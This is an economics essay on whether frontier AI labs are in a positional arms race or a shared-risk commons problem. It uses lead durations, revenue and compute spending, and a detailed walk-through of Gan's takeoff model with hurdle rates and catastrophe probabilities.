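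This is weak evidence for a shared reputation. A disaster with many deaths might give AI developers one, as Bhopal did for chemical companies. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up a safety institute, whose founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". By 2008, nearly three decades after the accident, US regulators had still not approved a new nuclear plant.

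### The "structural tragedy" framework

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, treats AI development as one of many "structural tragedies", which he defines by five conditions:

1. Several parties decide independently.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and those who seek an advantage harm the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all showed restraint than if none did.
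5. Some barrier, such as the lack of a central authority or of any way to check compliance, prevents the parties from enforcing a deal.

When all five conditions hold, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to seek an advantage. Dasdan finds all five in overgrazed pastures, security dilemmas, bank runs, ice hockey players' refusal to wear helmets, and AI.

The first four conditions describe a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players, so they fit a commons problem and a positional race equally well. If each of the three herdsmen from the earlier example must keep either two or three animals, and nobody can enforce a deal, their game meets all five conditions. The contest for a prize of 12 also meets them if each of the three rivals must spend either 1 or 2.67.

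Bank runs don't belong on the list, because depositors have a reason to withdraw only if they fear that others will. Dasdan observes that deposit insurance stopped runs on insured deposits by removing the fear of losing money. Similar reassurance would not stop herdsmen from adding animals, because they gain from an extra animal whatever the others do. Labs that would slow down if they were sure their rivals would too are closer to depositors than to herdsmen.

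### Do developers already have enough reason to be careful?

Some sceptics accept that competition speeds up AI development but doubt that it makes development much faster than it should be. If what is best for each lab is close to what is best for everyone, there is no commons problem, whatever the labs share.

Part of their case is that delaying AI would also lead to deaths. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The people who run the labs would also suffer in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to avoid one. Some political incentives already favor slowing AI down. A politician who restricts chip exports or regulates AI gets the credit at home, while people worldwide wait longer for the benefits.

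A lab can be exposed to a danger and still take only a small part of it into account. Herdsmen overgraze even though they suffer from it too. A lab's chief executive could die in a catastrophe like everybody else, but stands to gain far more than most people if the gamble pays off. A lab that slows down also removes only its own part of the danger, and may go bankrupt instead of making enormous profits.

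This reply shows that private and social interests differ, but the harm from delay still has to be weighed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a year's delay would lead to 5 million deaths because cures came later, and that a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. The delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 1,600. Someone who expects a year of safety research to cut the chance by one percentage point should want the delay, since that reduction would save 80 million lives on average, but someone who expects the labs to waste the year should not. Labs also capture only part of the value of a cure, so they could even be moving too slowly, as Chung's model of useful research allows when a lead brings little advantage. The sceptics' conclusion therefore depends on delay adding very little safety, and developers' shared exposure to the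 danger does not establish that.

The sceptics also proposed a test of whether labs truly wanted to slow down together. Labs that did would lobby for limits on everyone while going as fast as they could in the meantime. The sceptics knew of no such lobbying, but there has been some since September 2026. Amodei has asked for limits on the pace of progress across all frontier labs in democratic countries, with government support, and then for an attempt at a global agreement. The only step in his plan that Anthropic has committed to take alone is to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

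That behaviour meets the test, but it could have another explanation. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, accuses AI companies of frightening the public to get a regulatory "moat" that would keep smaller competitors from catching up. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice commercial advantage, which would suit a company in the lead. Support for a common limit from labs that are well behind would be better evidence, since they have no lead to protect.

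## How much of a lab's reward depends on being ahead?

A lab may hurry because better AI models earn more money whatever its rivals sell, or because they earn more only when they beat the rivals' models. The positional arms race model applies only in the second case, where the reward depends on rank, as it does for candidates competing for one job. The first case is like insulating a roof, which saves a household the same amount on heating whatever its neighbours do.

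### The economics of research races

Economists have studied this question with models of companies racing to invent something, including early ones by Glenn Loury in 1979 and by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980. A company that speeds up lowers its rivals' chances of winning and ignores their loss, which pushes it towards too much research. But it also creates knowledge that others can build on, and products that are worth more to customers than they pay. The company can't collect that extra value, which pushes it towards too little research.

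In *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, Doraszelski (2008) shows how the balance depends on what the loser gets. In the model, two identical companies look for the same discovery. Each company's chance of finding it at any moment is proportional to its research effort, and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The first to succeed wins a prize, and the other may earn something by copying the discovery. Doraszelski compares the effort the companies choose as rivals with the effort that would maximise their joint profit.

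When the winner takes everything, each company puts in nearly twice the optimal effort, and the race wastes about 12 per cent of its potential value. When the loser can copy the discovery instantly and for free, each puts in little more than half the optimal effort, because it would rather the other paid for the research, and the waste is about 5 per cent. In general, the companies do too much research if coming second is worth less than still being in the race. With Doraszelski's numbers, that happens when the loser earns less than about 52 per cent as much as the winner.

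These comparisons leave out the gains to everyone else. Doraszelski cites Mansfield and colleagues, who studied 17 industrial innovations and estimated a median return of 56 per cent for society and 25 per cent for the innovating company. By Doraszelski's equations, the effort in the winner-takes-all race would be exactly right if the discovery were worth about three times as much to society as to the winner. Benefits that large could justify even a fierce race if the technology carried no risk of catastrophe.

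A lab leads the AI race only until a rival releases something better. The reward for being ahead therefore depends on how long leads last and how much more the leader earns during that time.

### How long leads last

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, held first place for about a year. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

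In autumn 2026 the lead changed even faster. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 points and Fable 5.1 164. Astra held the record for almost ten weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.2 at 174 and Astra at 169, Epoch AI's revised score for it. About a week later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes them as the top two models on the index.

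Some of these leads may not have been real. Bogaart and colleagues calculate only a 72 per cent probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Rank also depends on the kind of work. Lee found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 points to 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on commercially valuable work in 11 fields and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, although it was bad at software engineering. Two labs can therefore each lead in the work their own customers care about, which makes the market less winner-take-all.

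Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the leading closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days earlier a closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open-weight flagships were about two to six months behind when they came out, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 71 days, and DeepSeek-R1, at 130, so the lag does not seem to be shrinking steadily.

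Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months in 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity skills. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide to what customers get, because developers can tune a model to public test questions.

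A leading lab can therefore expect its closest rivals to catch up within weeks or a few months, and free imitators to arrive some months after that. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the leaders' advantage could be larger than the public record shows.

### What a lead earns

Even a short lead would be valuable if customers switched to the best model at once, as some do. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, describes paying for OpenAI's coding tool again within days of Astra's release, while still running an AI agent on Anthropic's models. When a customer uses both labs' models like this, one lab's gain need not be the other's loss. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites OpenRouter figures showing that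 Google's new Neon model gained market share soon after its release in late November. But OpenRouter lets developers use many companies' models through one account, so its customers can switch unusually easily.

Large businesses probably switch labs more slowly. CFi.CN's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, argues that a company that has built Claude into its daily work would find it expensive to leave, but offers no data on this. If the article is right, a lab can keep earning from a lead after losing it, and a new leader gains less from overtaking.

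OpenAI's revenue that autumn gives a rough test of the value of being ahead. TickerTrends (2026), a data company, estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) rose by 13.4 per cent in the four weeks to 24 September, a period that included Astra's release, but by only 1.9 per cent between 2 October and 25 November. Forlini reports that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below the company's target. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed this at least partly on the poor reception of GPT-6.2.

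OpenAI's revenue rose when it took the lead, but customers' dislike of its next model, GPT-6.2, doesn't explain why growth later stalled. Growth had already slowed in early October, when Astra held the record and GPT-6.2 was more than a month away. OpenAI then spent five weeks at the top of the index with hardly any growth. Customers may care less about overall rank than about particular uses, especially software engineering, where Lee found OpenAI's new models weak, as did Kan and colleagues.

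The estimates are also noisy. TickerTrends' figures rise by 9 per cent between 24 September and 2 October, and they end well above the $50 billion that Forlini reports. One company's revenue over one autumn is weak evidence either way.

Anthropic did better financially than OpenAI, though its leads on the index were small and brief. CFi.CN reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, though part of the difference comes from how the two companies count sales through cloud providers. For each dollar of revenue, Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of 15 cents, while OpenAI lost $1.09. Forlini attributes much of Anthropic's strength to its business customers.

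Prices are clearer evidence that some customers pay extra for the best model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares Claude Fable 5 with an open-weight model that scored two points lower and cost 30 per cent as much. Mozilla also found that both open and closed models could handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but only closed models could so far handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours.

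The extra value of the best models seems to lie in difficult work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends it for long or complex tasks. Kan and colleagues write that for many tasks it is already not worth its cost. According to the newsletter Interconnects, labs can still charge a premium because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models never quite catch up.

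Competition may limit that premium. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price than the previous version's, even though the new model was faster and set a record. Cheaper computing could also explain the price cut.

### What the spending shows

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

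The labs have made large commitments of their own. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, puts the company's compute commitments at about $800 billion. CFi.CN puts OpenAI's at about $750 billion through the end of 2029. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter, before the adjustments in CFi.CN's figure. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year.

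Companies building a productive new industry would also borrow heavily, build ahead of demand and lose money at first, so these sums don't prove that labs are in an arms race. Chowdhury and Sheremeta's result that different contests can produce identical spending applies here too.

Suppose two labs each spend $10 billion on a data centre, and each then sells $12 billion worth of AI services from it. Customers may have been waiting for more capacity, in which case each lab would have sold just as much if the other had built nothing, and the spending increased total sales. Or customers may buy the same total as before from whichever lab serves them better, in which case each lab builds only to avoid losing its $12 billion to the other. The labs' accounts look the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, one would need to know what each lab would have earned if its rival had not built.

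Data centres are also less positional than the models that run on them. A company whose own model fails can rent its computers to someone else, and Oracle's AI business consists largely of renting out computers. A data centre can still do useful work after a better one appears, unlike a model, which loses much of its value. OpenAI's flat revenue may mean that labs are building more than customers will pay for, but productive booms often end in overbuilding too.

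At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need nearly twelve years of revenue to cover the $800 billion in commitments. It must expect either a much larger market or a lead that earns far more than any lab's lead has so far.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

Economists call inventions such as electricity and telecommunications general-purpose technologies because people can use them in almost every kind of work. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) classes AI as one and argues that the arms race metaphor obscures AI's potential to drive growth. If a hospital uses AI to schedule operations better, its patients benefit whether or not other hospitals do the same. The gains from many such uses add up, whereas job candidates who all buy better suits for an interview gain no advantage over each other.

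Electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, and the Bennett School expects AI's benefits to depend on further investments and on applications that people find useful. It also concedes that AI has not yet been shown to raise economic growth. On this view, it matters little for the economy which lab is a few months ahead.

Yet Bennett School describes the leading AI companies as being in "something close to a zero-sum game" for market share. The two claims are compatible, because a model's value to users can depend on its absolute quality while a lab's profit depends on its lead over rivals. Suppose that the best model saves a law firm $100 on each contract it checks and the second-best saves $90. If the second lab charges only what its model costs to run, the leader can charge at most $10 more before the firm switches. If both models improve and save $200 and $190, the firm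 gains another $100 on each contract, but the leader can still charge only $10 extra. If the second lab then catches up, the leader can no longer charge the extra $10, even though its model is as useful as before.

The example assumes that the second lab sells at cost. Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models. With so few sellers, prices could stay well above cost, and every lab would then earn something from the growth of the market, whatever its rank.

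Revenue so far suggests that the prize the labs are competing for is growing. Landymore reports that OpenAI's sales grew by 50 per cent between the second and third quarters, and Forlini reports that its annualized enterprise revenue doubled during the third quarter. Anthropic was growing too, though Mowshowitz thinks its growth slowed that quarter. Two rivals dividing a fixed prize could not both have grown. Chung's model of contests, in which the rivals' own research enlarges the prize, fits this market better than Tullock's raffle.

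### Leads that feed on themselves

A temporary lead could become far more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. A lab with the best model could use it to build the next one sooner and spend its extra revenue on more compute.

Suppose two labs follow the same path three months apart. If capability, measured on some suitable scale, doubles every year, the leader is 19 per cent ahead. If automated research shortens the doubling time to a month, the same three-month lead makes the leader's AI eight times as capable. The second lab still reaches each point only three months later, so the gap would be decisive only if the leader could use those months to do something permanent, such as signing up customers who never leave or buying most of the available chips. The lead would also grow beyond three months if the leader kept its best model for its own research.

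Anthropic appears to be planning for something like this. According to Mowshowitz, its prospectus makes "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, the core of the business plan, and says the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. A prospectus has to both persuade and warn investors, so this language is not a forecast, but Anthropic has still told investors that its future profits depend on winning this part of the race.

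The index shows little sign of a self-reinforcing lead so far. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, and Bogaart and colleagues mention AI's contribution to research as a possible cause of faster progress, but caution that the score is a single data point. OpenAI roughly matched that score about a week later. If leads were already reinforcing themselves, they should be getting longer, but the longest is still GPT-4's in 2023. However, public rankings would miss a lead that a lab was building in private.

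### The positional part of the reward

The clearest positional reward today is the premium that labs can charge for the hardest work. List prices and users' accounts are fairly good evidence that this premium exists, but nobody has shown how much of the labs' profit comes from it, and rivals soon compete it away. Income from routine work depends much less on rank, because the market for that work has been growing and a lab can sell a model that is good enough without having the best one.

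Access to money depends partly on being ahead, because investors compare the labs with one another. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November at a $1.5 trillion valuation, Landymore reports, while OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. This suggests that the labs compete for funds, though investors may simply prefer a profitable company to one that loses more than a dollar for each dollar it earns.

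A decisive lead from self-improving AI would be the most positional reward, close to the prize in Doraszelski's winner-takes-all race, but it has the weakest evidence behind it. The prospect of such a lead may still drive much of the racing, because a lab chooses its speed by what it expects a lead to be worth. If its executives believe that coming second in automated research would be ruinous, they will race for first place even if they are wrong.

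## How much of the racing comes from the shared risk and how much from the contest?

A lab may race because it bears only part of the danger it creates, or because it wants to finish ahead of its rivals. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts both motives into one model and removes them one at a time. If racing carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for about two thirds of the extra risk on average, and the labs' neglect of the shared danger accounts for the rest. If the chance is 25 per cent, the contest accounts for a little under half. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and rest on an assumption about how fast labs would race, so they are a better guide to how the two motives combine than to how large each one is.

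### Research, danger and delay

The model covers the takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering (a milestone called the Automated Coder) and ends when AI beats top human experts in every field. Three identical labs each choose a fixed research share, the fraction of their compute used to make models more capable. Another 5 per cent of compute goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

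Gan treats a research share of 50 per cent as full speed, at which the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, so the first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. Halving the share to 25 per cent lengthens the takeoff period to only 22 months. The delay is small because quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, and because a lab's total compute doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more compute at each stage.

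The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if none has happened yet. A hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to 12 per cent over a year, but the chance of catastrophe in that year is slightly lower, at 11 per cent, because the catastrophe can happen only once. When the labs go at full speed, the total hazard is 139 per cent, which means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

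Half of this risk comes from state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which grows with every month of use. The other half comes from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties. Step hazard grows with each gain in capability, however quickly the lab makes it. While a lab isn't improving its models, it avoids step hazard but still faces state hazard.

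Safety research lowers both hazards, and its lessons make later models safer too. In the scenario, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at any later stage to 36 per cent of what it would otherwise be. A lab that slows down therefore reaches each stage better prepared but spends more months exposed to its hazards. Gan defines the value of a month as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers total hazard. At full speed, a month's delay removes 10.8 per cent through extra knowledge and adds 2.6 per cent through extra exposure, a net reduction of 8.3 per cent when calculated from unrounded figures.

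Each extra month of delay adds less safety than the one before, because the earlier months have already removed much of the danger. How long the labs delay therefore depends on how much safety they require from each extra month.

### The prize

A lab that gets through the takeoff period has a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize worth Π for commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of this for everyone. Gan sets the prize at three times B, so with three labs it is half of what they stand to gain in total. Gan writes this fraction as π.

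The chance of winning depends on when each lab arrives at the end of the takeoff period. Gan uses a logit contest, which is Hirshleifer's difference form with arrival dates in place of effort:

odds of lab A against lab B = e^(κ × number of months by which A arrives before B)

Contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. When κ is zero, every lab has the same chance regardless of when it arrives, and when κ is very high, the first to arrive almost certainly wins. At Gan's value of 0.075, each month of head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8 per cent, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals wins 55 per cent of the time if those rivals arrive at the same time as each other, compared with a third of the time if all three labs arrive at the same time.

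In this model, a lab's odds of winning depend only on the gaps between the labs' arrival dates, so if every lab arrives a month earlier, nobody's odds change. The prize is therefore purely positional, while the hazard depends on what all the labs do, just as the damage to Hardin's pasture depends on what all the herders do.

### When a racing lab stops speeding up

Suppose that N labs are level, and one of them considers arriving a month later. The delay affects its expected payoff in three ways.

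1. **Safety.** The lab's own models create 1/N of the field's hazard. If the value of a month is V, the delay lowers the field's hazard by V/N, which raises the lab's expected payoff by the same percentage.
2. **Waiting.** The lab receives its payoff a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate. Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent, or 3 per cent a year.
3. **Odds.** With three labs, the lab's chance of winning falls by 1.67 percentage points from one third. The prize is worth one and a half times the lab's expected payoff, so the lab loses 2.5 per cent of that payoff. The general formula for this loss is κ(N − 1)π/N.

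At its preferred speed, the lab gains exactly as much from the last month of delay as it loses:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition that Gan calls the racing hurdle:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

When three labs are racing, each accepts another month's delay only if the delay removes at least 8.3 per cent of the hazard. Gan divides this hurdle into 0.25 percentage points for discounting (r), 0.50 for the hazard externality ((N − 1)r) and 7.5 for the contest (κ(N − 1)π).

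A common rule delays every lab together, so the field's hazard falls by the whole of V and no lab loses ground to a rival. The only loss left is from waiting, so the hurdle drops to r, or 0.25 per cent a month. The three companies would therefore accept a month's delay together for one thirty-third of the safety benefit they would need to delay alone.

### Taking out one force at a time

Gan then works out what the labs would do if only one of the two forces acted on them. To remove the contest, Gan sets κ to zero. Each lab still counts only a third of the hazard it adds, which gives a hurdle of Nr, or 0.75 per cent. To remove the hazard externality, Gan has each lab count all the hazard its research adds while still competing for the prize. The hurdle is then r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.75 per cent.

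| | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Without the hazard externality | 2.75 | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Without the contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are Gan's own. A research share of 0.06 per cent is less of a halt than it looks, because compute that doubles every six months grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. By the end, that share is more than all the compute a lab had at the start.

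Moving from racing to a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent. Removing the contest first lowers it to 12 per cent, which accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points, or 91 per cent of the reduction. The hazard externality then accounts for the remaining 6 points.

If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the chance falls to 33 per cent, which closes 42 points of the gap. Removing the contest then closes the other 27 points, or 39 per cent of the gap. The contest's share is 91 per cent when it is removed first, so its average over the two orders is 65 per cent. Someone could describe the same race as almost entirely a contest or as mostly a problem of shared risk, depending on the order.

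### Why no single split is correct

The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. The hazard externality multiplies the common rule's hurdle of 0.25 by 3, the contest multiplies it by 11, and together they multiply it by 33. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as much safety to make up for anything it loses by waiting, including its chance at the prize.

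The hazard externality alone would raise the hurdle by 0.5 percentage points and the contest alone would raise it by 2.5, but together they raise it by 8. The remaining 5 points arise only when both forces are present, and the model gives no basis for assigning them to one or the other. Gan counts all 5 toward the contest and so attributes 94 per cent of the increase to it. If the contest were added first and the externality second, the contest's share would be only 31 per cent.

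A fuel bill works the same way. Suppose a driver spends $10 a week on fuel. If the price doubles and the driver travels three times as far, the bill rises by $50, to $60. The higher price alone would have added $10 and the extra distance alone $20, so the remaining $20 comes from the two combined.

Averaging over the possible orders is a standard way to divide the part of the racing that the two causes produce together. Economists call the result the Shapley value, and *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses it to explain why one forecast differs from another. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) explains that it is the only rule that meets four fairness conditions, including that the shares add up to the whole and that two causes that always contribute equally get equal shares.

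Those conditions make the average reasonable, but it is still a convention rather than a fact about the race, and other conventions give different answers. For example, logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so on a logarithmic scale the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the increase in the hurdle whichever force comes first. The rows of the table are more useful than any of these percentages for choosing a remedy, because they give the risk that would remain if a policy dealt with only one of the forces.

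### What changes if AI is less dangerous

Gan repeats the exercise assuming a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule would then lower the chance to 3.8 per cent. The gap between the two is 21 points, down from 69, and the contest explains less of it.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle (% a month) | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Hazard externality multiplies the hurdle by | 3 | 3 |
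| Contest multiplies the hurdle by | 11 | 2.3 |
| Part of the gap that the contest explains if Gan removes it first | 91% | 69% |
| Part that it explains if Gan removes the hazard externality first | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The hazard externality still triples the hurdle because there are still three labs, but the contest becomes weaker because of how Gan sets its strength. Nobody has measured contest sensitivity (κ), so Gan assumes that racing labs would put 50 per cent of their compute into research and finds the κ that would make them do so. Only a strong contest could explain why labs refuse a month's delay that would remove 8.3 per cent of hazard, but a weak one is enough if the delay would remove only 1.7 per cent.

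At still lower levels of risk, the labs in the model would race even without a contest. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a month's delay is worth 0.63 per cent, less than the 0.75 per cent that labs would demand even if they drew lots for the prize. Discounting and the hazard externality would then push them past a research share of 50 per cent, so no value of κ fits the assumption. This happens whenever the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 per cent. As the risk falls towards that limit, the contest's share of the gap, if Gan removes the contest first, drops to 58 per cent at a risk of 20 per cent, 35 per cent at a risk of 15 per cent, and zero at the limit.

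Expert opinion does not settle which part of this range to use. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, which fall below the limit, and that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25 per cent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher than these estimates because the model assumes a full-speed takeoff, while the forecasters also allowed for futures without one. That is a good reason to adjust the survey estimates upwards, but it doesn't justify a figure as high as 75 per cent.

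### More labs, more racing

In Gan's model, a single lab would behave as if under a common rule, like the sole owner of Gordon's fishery. With two labs, the hurdle is 5.0 per cent a month, the labs put 11 per cent of their compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With three, the hurdle is 8.3 per cent and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. With four, the hurdle is 10.6 per cent, and the labs put all their compute into research except the 5 per cent for safety, which leaves none for customers and raises the chance of catastrophe to 81 per cent.

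The shared risk and the contest both drive more racing as the number of labs grows. With each added lab, every lab takes into account a smaller share of the danger and has one more rival to take the prize from. Most of the harm comes from adding the second lab, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 6 to 53 per cent, much as Karpoff would expect from fisheries.

These results assume that a new lab adds no danger by itself. Three labs working at a given speed create the same total hazard as two at that speed, so the risk rises only because everyone races harder. Gan also tries the more natural assumption that each lab adds its own fixed amount of hazard. The pressure from the contest then peaks at three labs, and each lab may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises in all of Gan's calculations, which go up to five labs.

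### The contest as a residual

In this model, Gan assumes a racing speed and attributes to the contest whatever part of that speed the other two motives don't explain. The contest's share therefore includes anything else that makes labs hurry.

Optimism is the most important example. The labs in Gan's model know the true risk. But suppose the true chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent and lab leaders believe it is 10 per cent. By the arithmetic above, even with no prize at stake, they would put more than half of their compute into research. An economist who assumed they knew the true risk would conclude that a fierce contest was driving them. Leaders of frontier labs call the race dangerous, but their statements don't show what probability they act on.

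Impatience would have a similar effect. Gan discounts the labs' payoffs at 3 per cent a year, a low rate for risky companies. At 12 per cent a year, r is 1 per cent a month, and the hurdle for labs without a contest would rise from 0.75 to 3 per cent. In the table of four cases, that hurdle corresponds to a chance of catastrophe of about a third. Removing the contest first would then close roughly two thirds of the gap, instead of 91 per cent.

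Gan tests the result by changing other inputs one at a time. When Gan removes the contest first, its share stays between 69 and 96 per cent, and its average share across the two orders of removal drops below half only when the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent. But in most of these tests Gan also resets κ so that the labs still race at 50 per cent, and the contest's share is again whatever is left over. The tests show that the arithmetic is stable once the racing speed is given, but they can't show that a prize would make labs race at that speed.

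The fit also cannot separate κ from π, because a small prize that depends heavily on being early produces the same racing as a large prize that depends only a little on being early.

### Where the other numbers come from

Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of labs from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group offered those figures "for the sake of example" and said it was "highly uncertain" about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe.

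Gan's figure for how much safety research achieves has an even weaker basis. The AI Futures Project guessed that outside risk assessors, together with a government cap on each company's risk, could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. Gan applies the 40 per cent to a different policy, a 12-month pause during which compute also stops growing, and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. Gan (2026) acknowledges in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, that nobody has measured this productivity in terms of hazard. If it were a quarter lower than assumed, and κ stayed the same, racing labs would put 95 per cent of compute into research and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 89 per cent. If it were zero, delay would only add exposure, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common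 rule.

If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50 per cent the labs' best choice. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each month is more dangerous and delay brings less benefit. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals chose 50 per cent would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to race as fast as possible. If Gan instead keeps κ at 0.075, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months race at the maximum of 95 per cent, and the contest's share of the gap hardly changes.

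A takeoff that short now looks plausible. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported new AI Futures Project forecasts that gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If the Automated Coder had not arrived by the time of publication, meeting that date would leave less than 14 months for the whole takeoff. Less than three months earlier, the same group's most aggressive forecaster had given only even odds that a much less capable system, an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers, would arrive before 2029. Forecasts that can change this much in under three months are a weak basis for precise percentages.

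### Who and what the model leaves out

The common rule in Gan's model maximises the labs' joint payoff rather than the public good. Customers appear only as users of spare compute. Under the rule they would get nearly all of the labs' computing power, but they would wait 69 months for models that racing would deliver in 18 if it did not end in catastrophe. The calculation leaves out any lives lost because cures came later, which would justify going faster than the common rule. It also leaves out the people outside the labs whom a catastrophe would kill, which would justify going slower. The 69 months are therefore not an estimate of the best delay for society.

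Some of that delay comes from making each lab keep one research share throughout. At full speed, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, so labs that could vary their speed might go quickly while the models were still weak and slow down near the end. The AI Futures Project makes this objection to fixed compute shares in general, since most of the extra time they add comes at low levels of capability, where it helps least. A more flexible common rule could probably reach the same level of risk in less time.

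Fixed shares also rule out a race in which labs watch one another and respond. A lab that had fallen a year behind might give up or take more risks to catch up, but the model allows neither. It compares only identical labs, although Anthropic and OpenAI differ in finances and products.

The main lesson still holds, though the specific percentages need better evidence. A prize for speed and a danger that falls mostly on others make each other worse in any model where a lab weighs its private gain against its own share of the harm.

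### How to measure the contest

κ would be the most useful number to measure, because the results depend on it so heavily. If κ were half of Gan's value, labs would put 8 per cent of their compute into research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 per cent. If it were twice Gan's value, the share of compute put into research would reach its 95 per cent limit and the chance of catastrophe would be 81 per cent.

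Market data could provide one estimate. Gan's formula implies that a lab three months ahead of an otherwise equal rival should win 56 per cent of the time. Treating market share as a share of the prize, researchers could compare labs' leads in months with their later shares of revenue. OpenAI's revenue hardly grew during the five weeks it led the capabilities index in autumn 2026, which suggests a low κ, though this is only one case. The harder problem is that a well-run lab is likely to be both early and good at selling. Delays unrelated to management or demand, such as those caused by a power failure during training, would give cleaner evidence.

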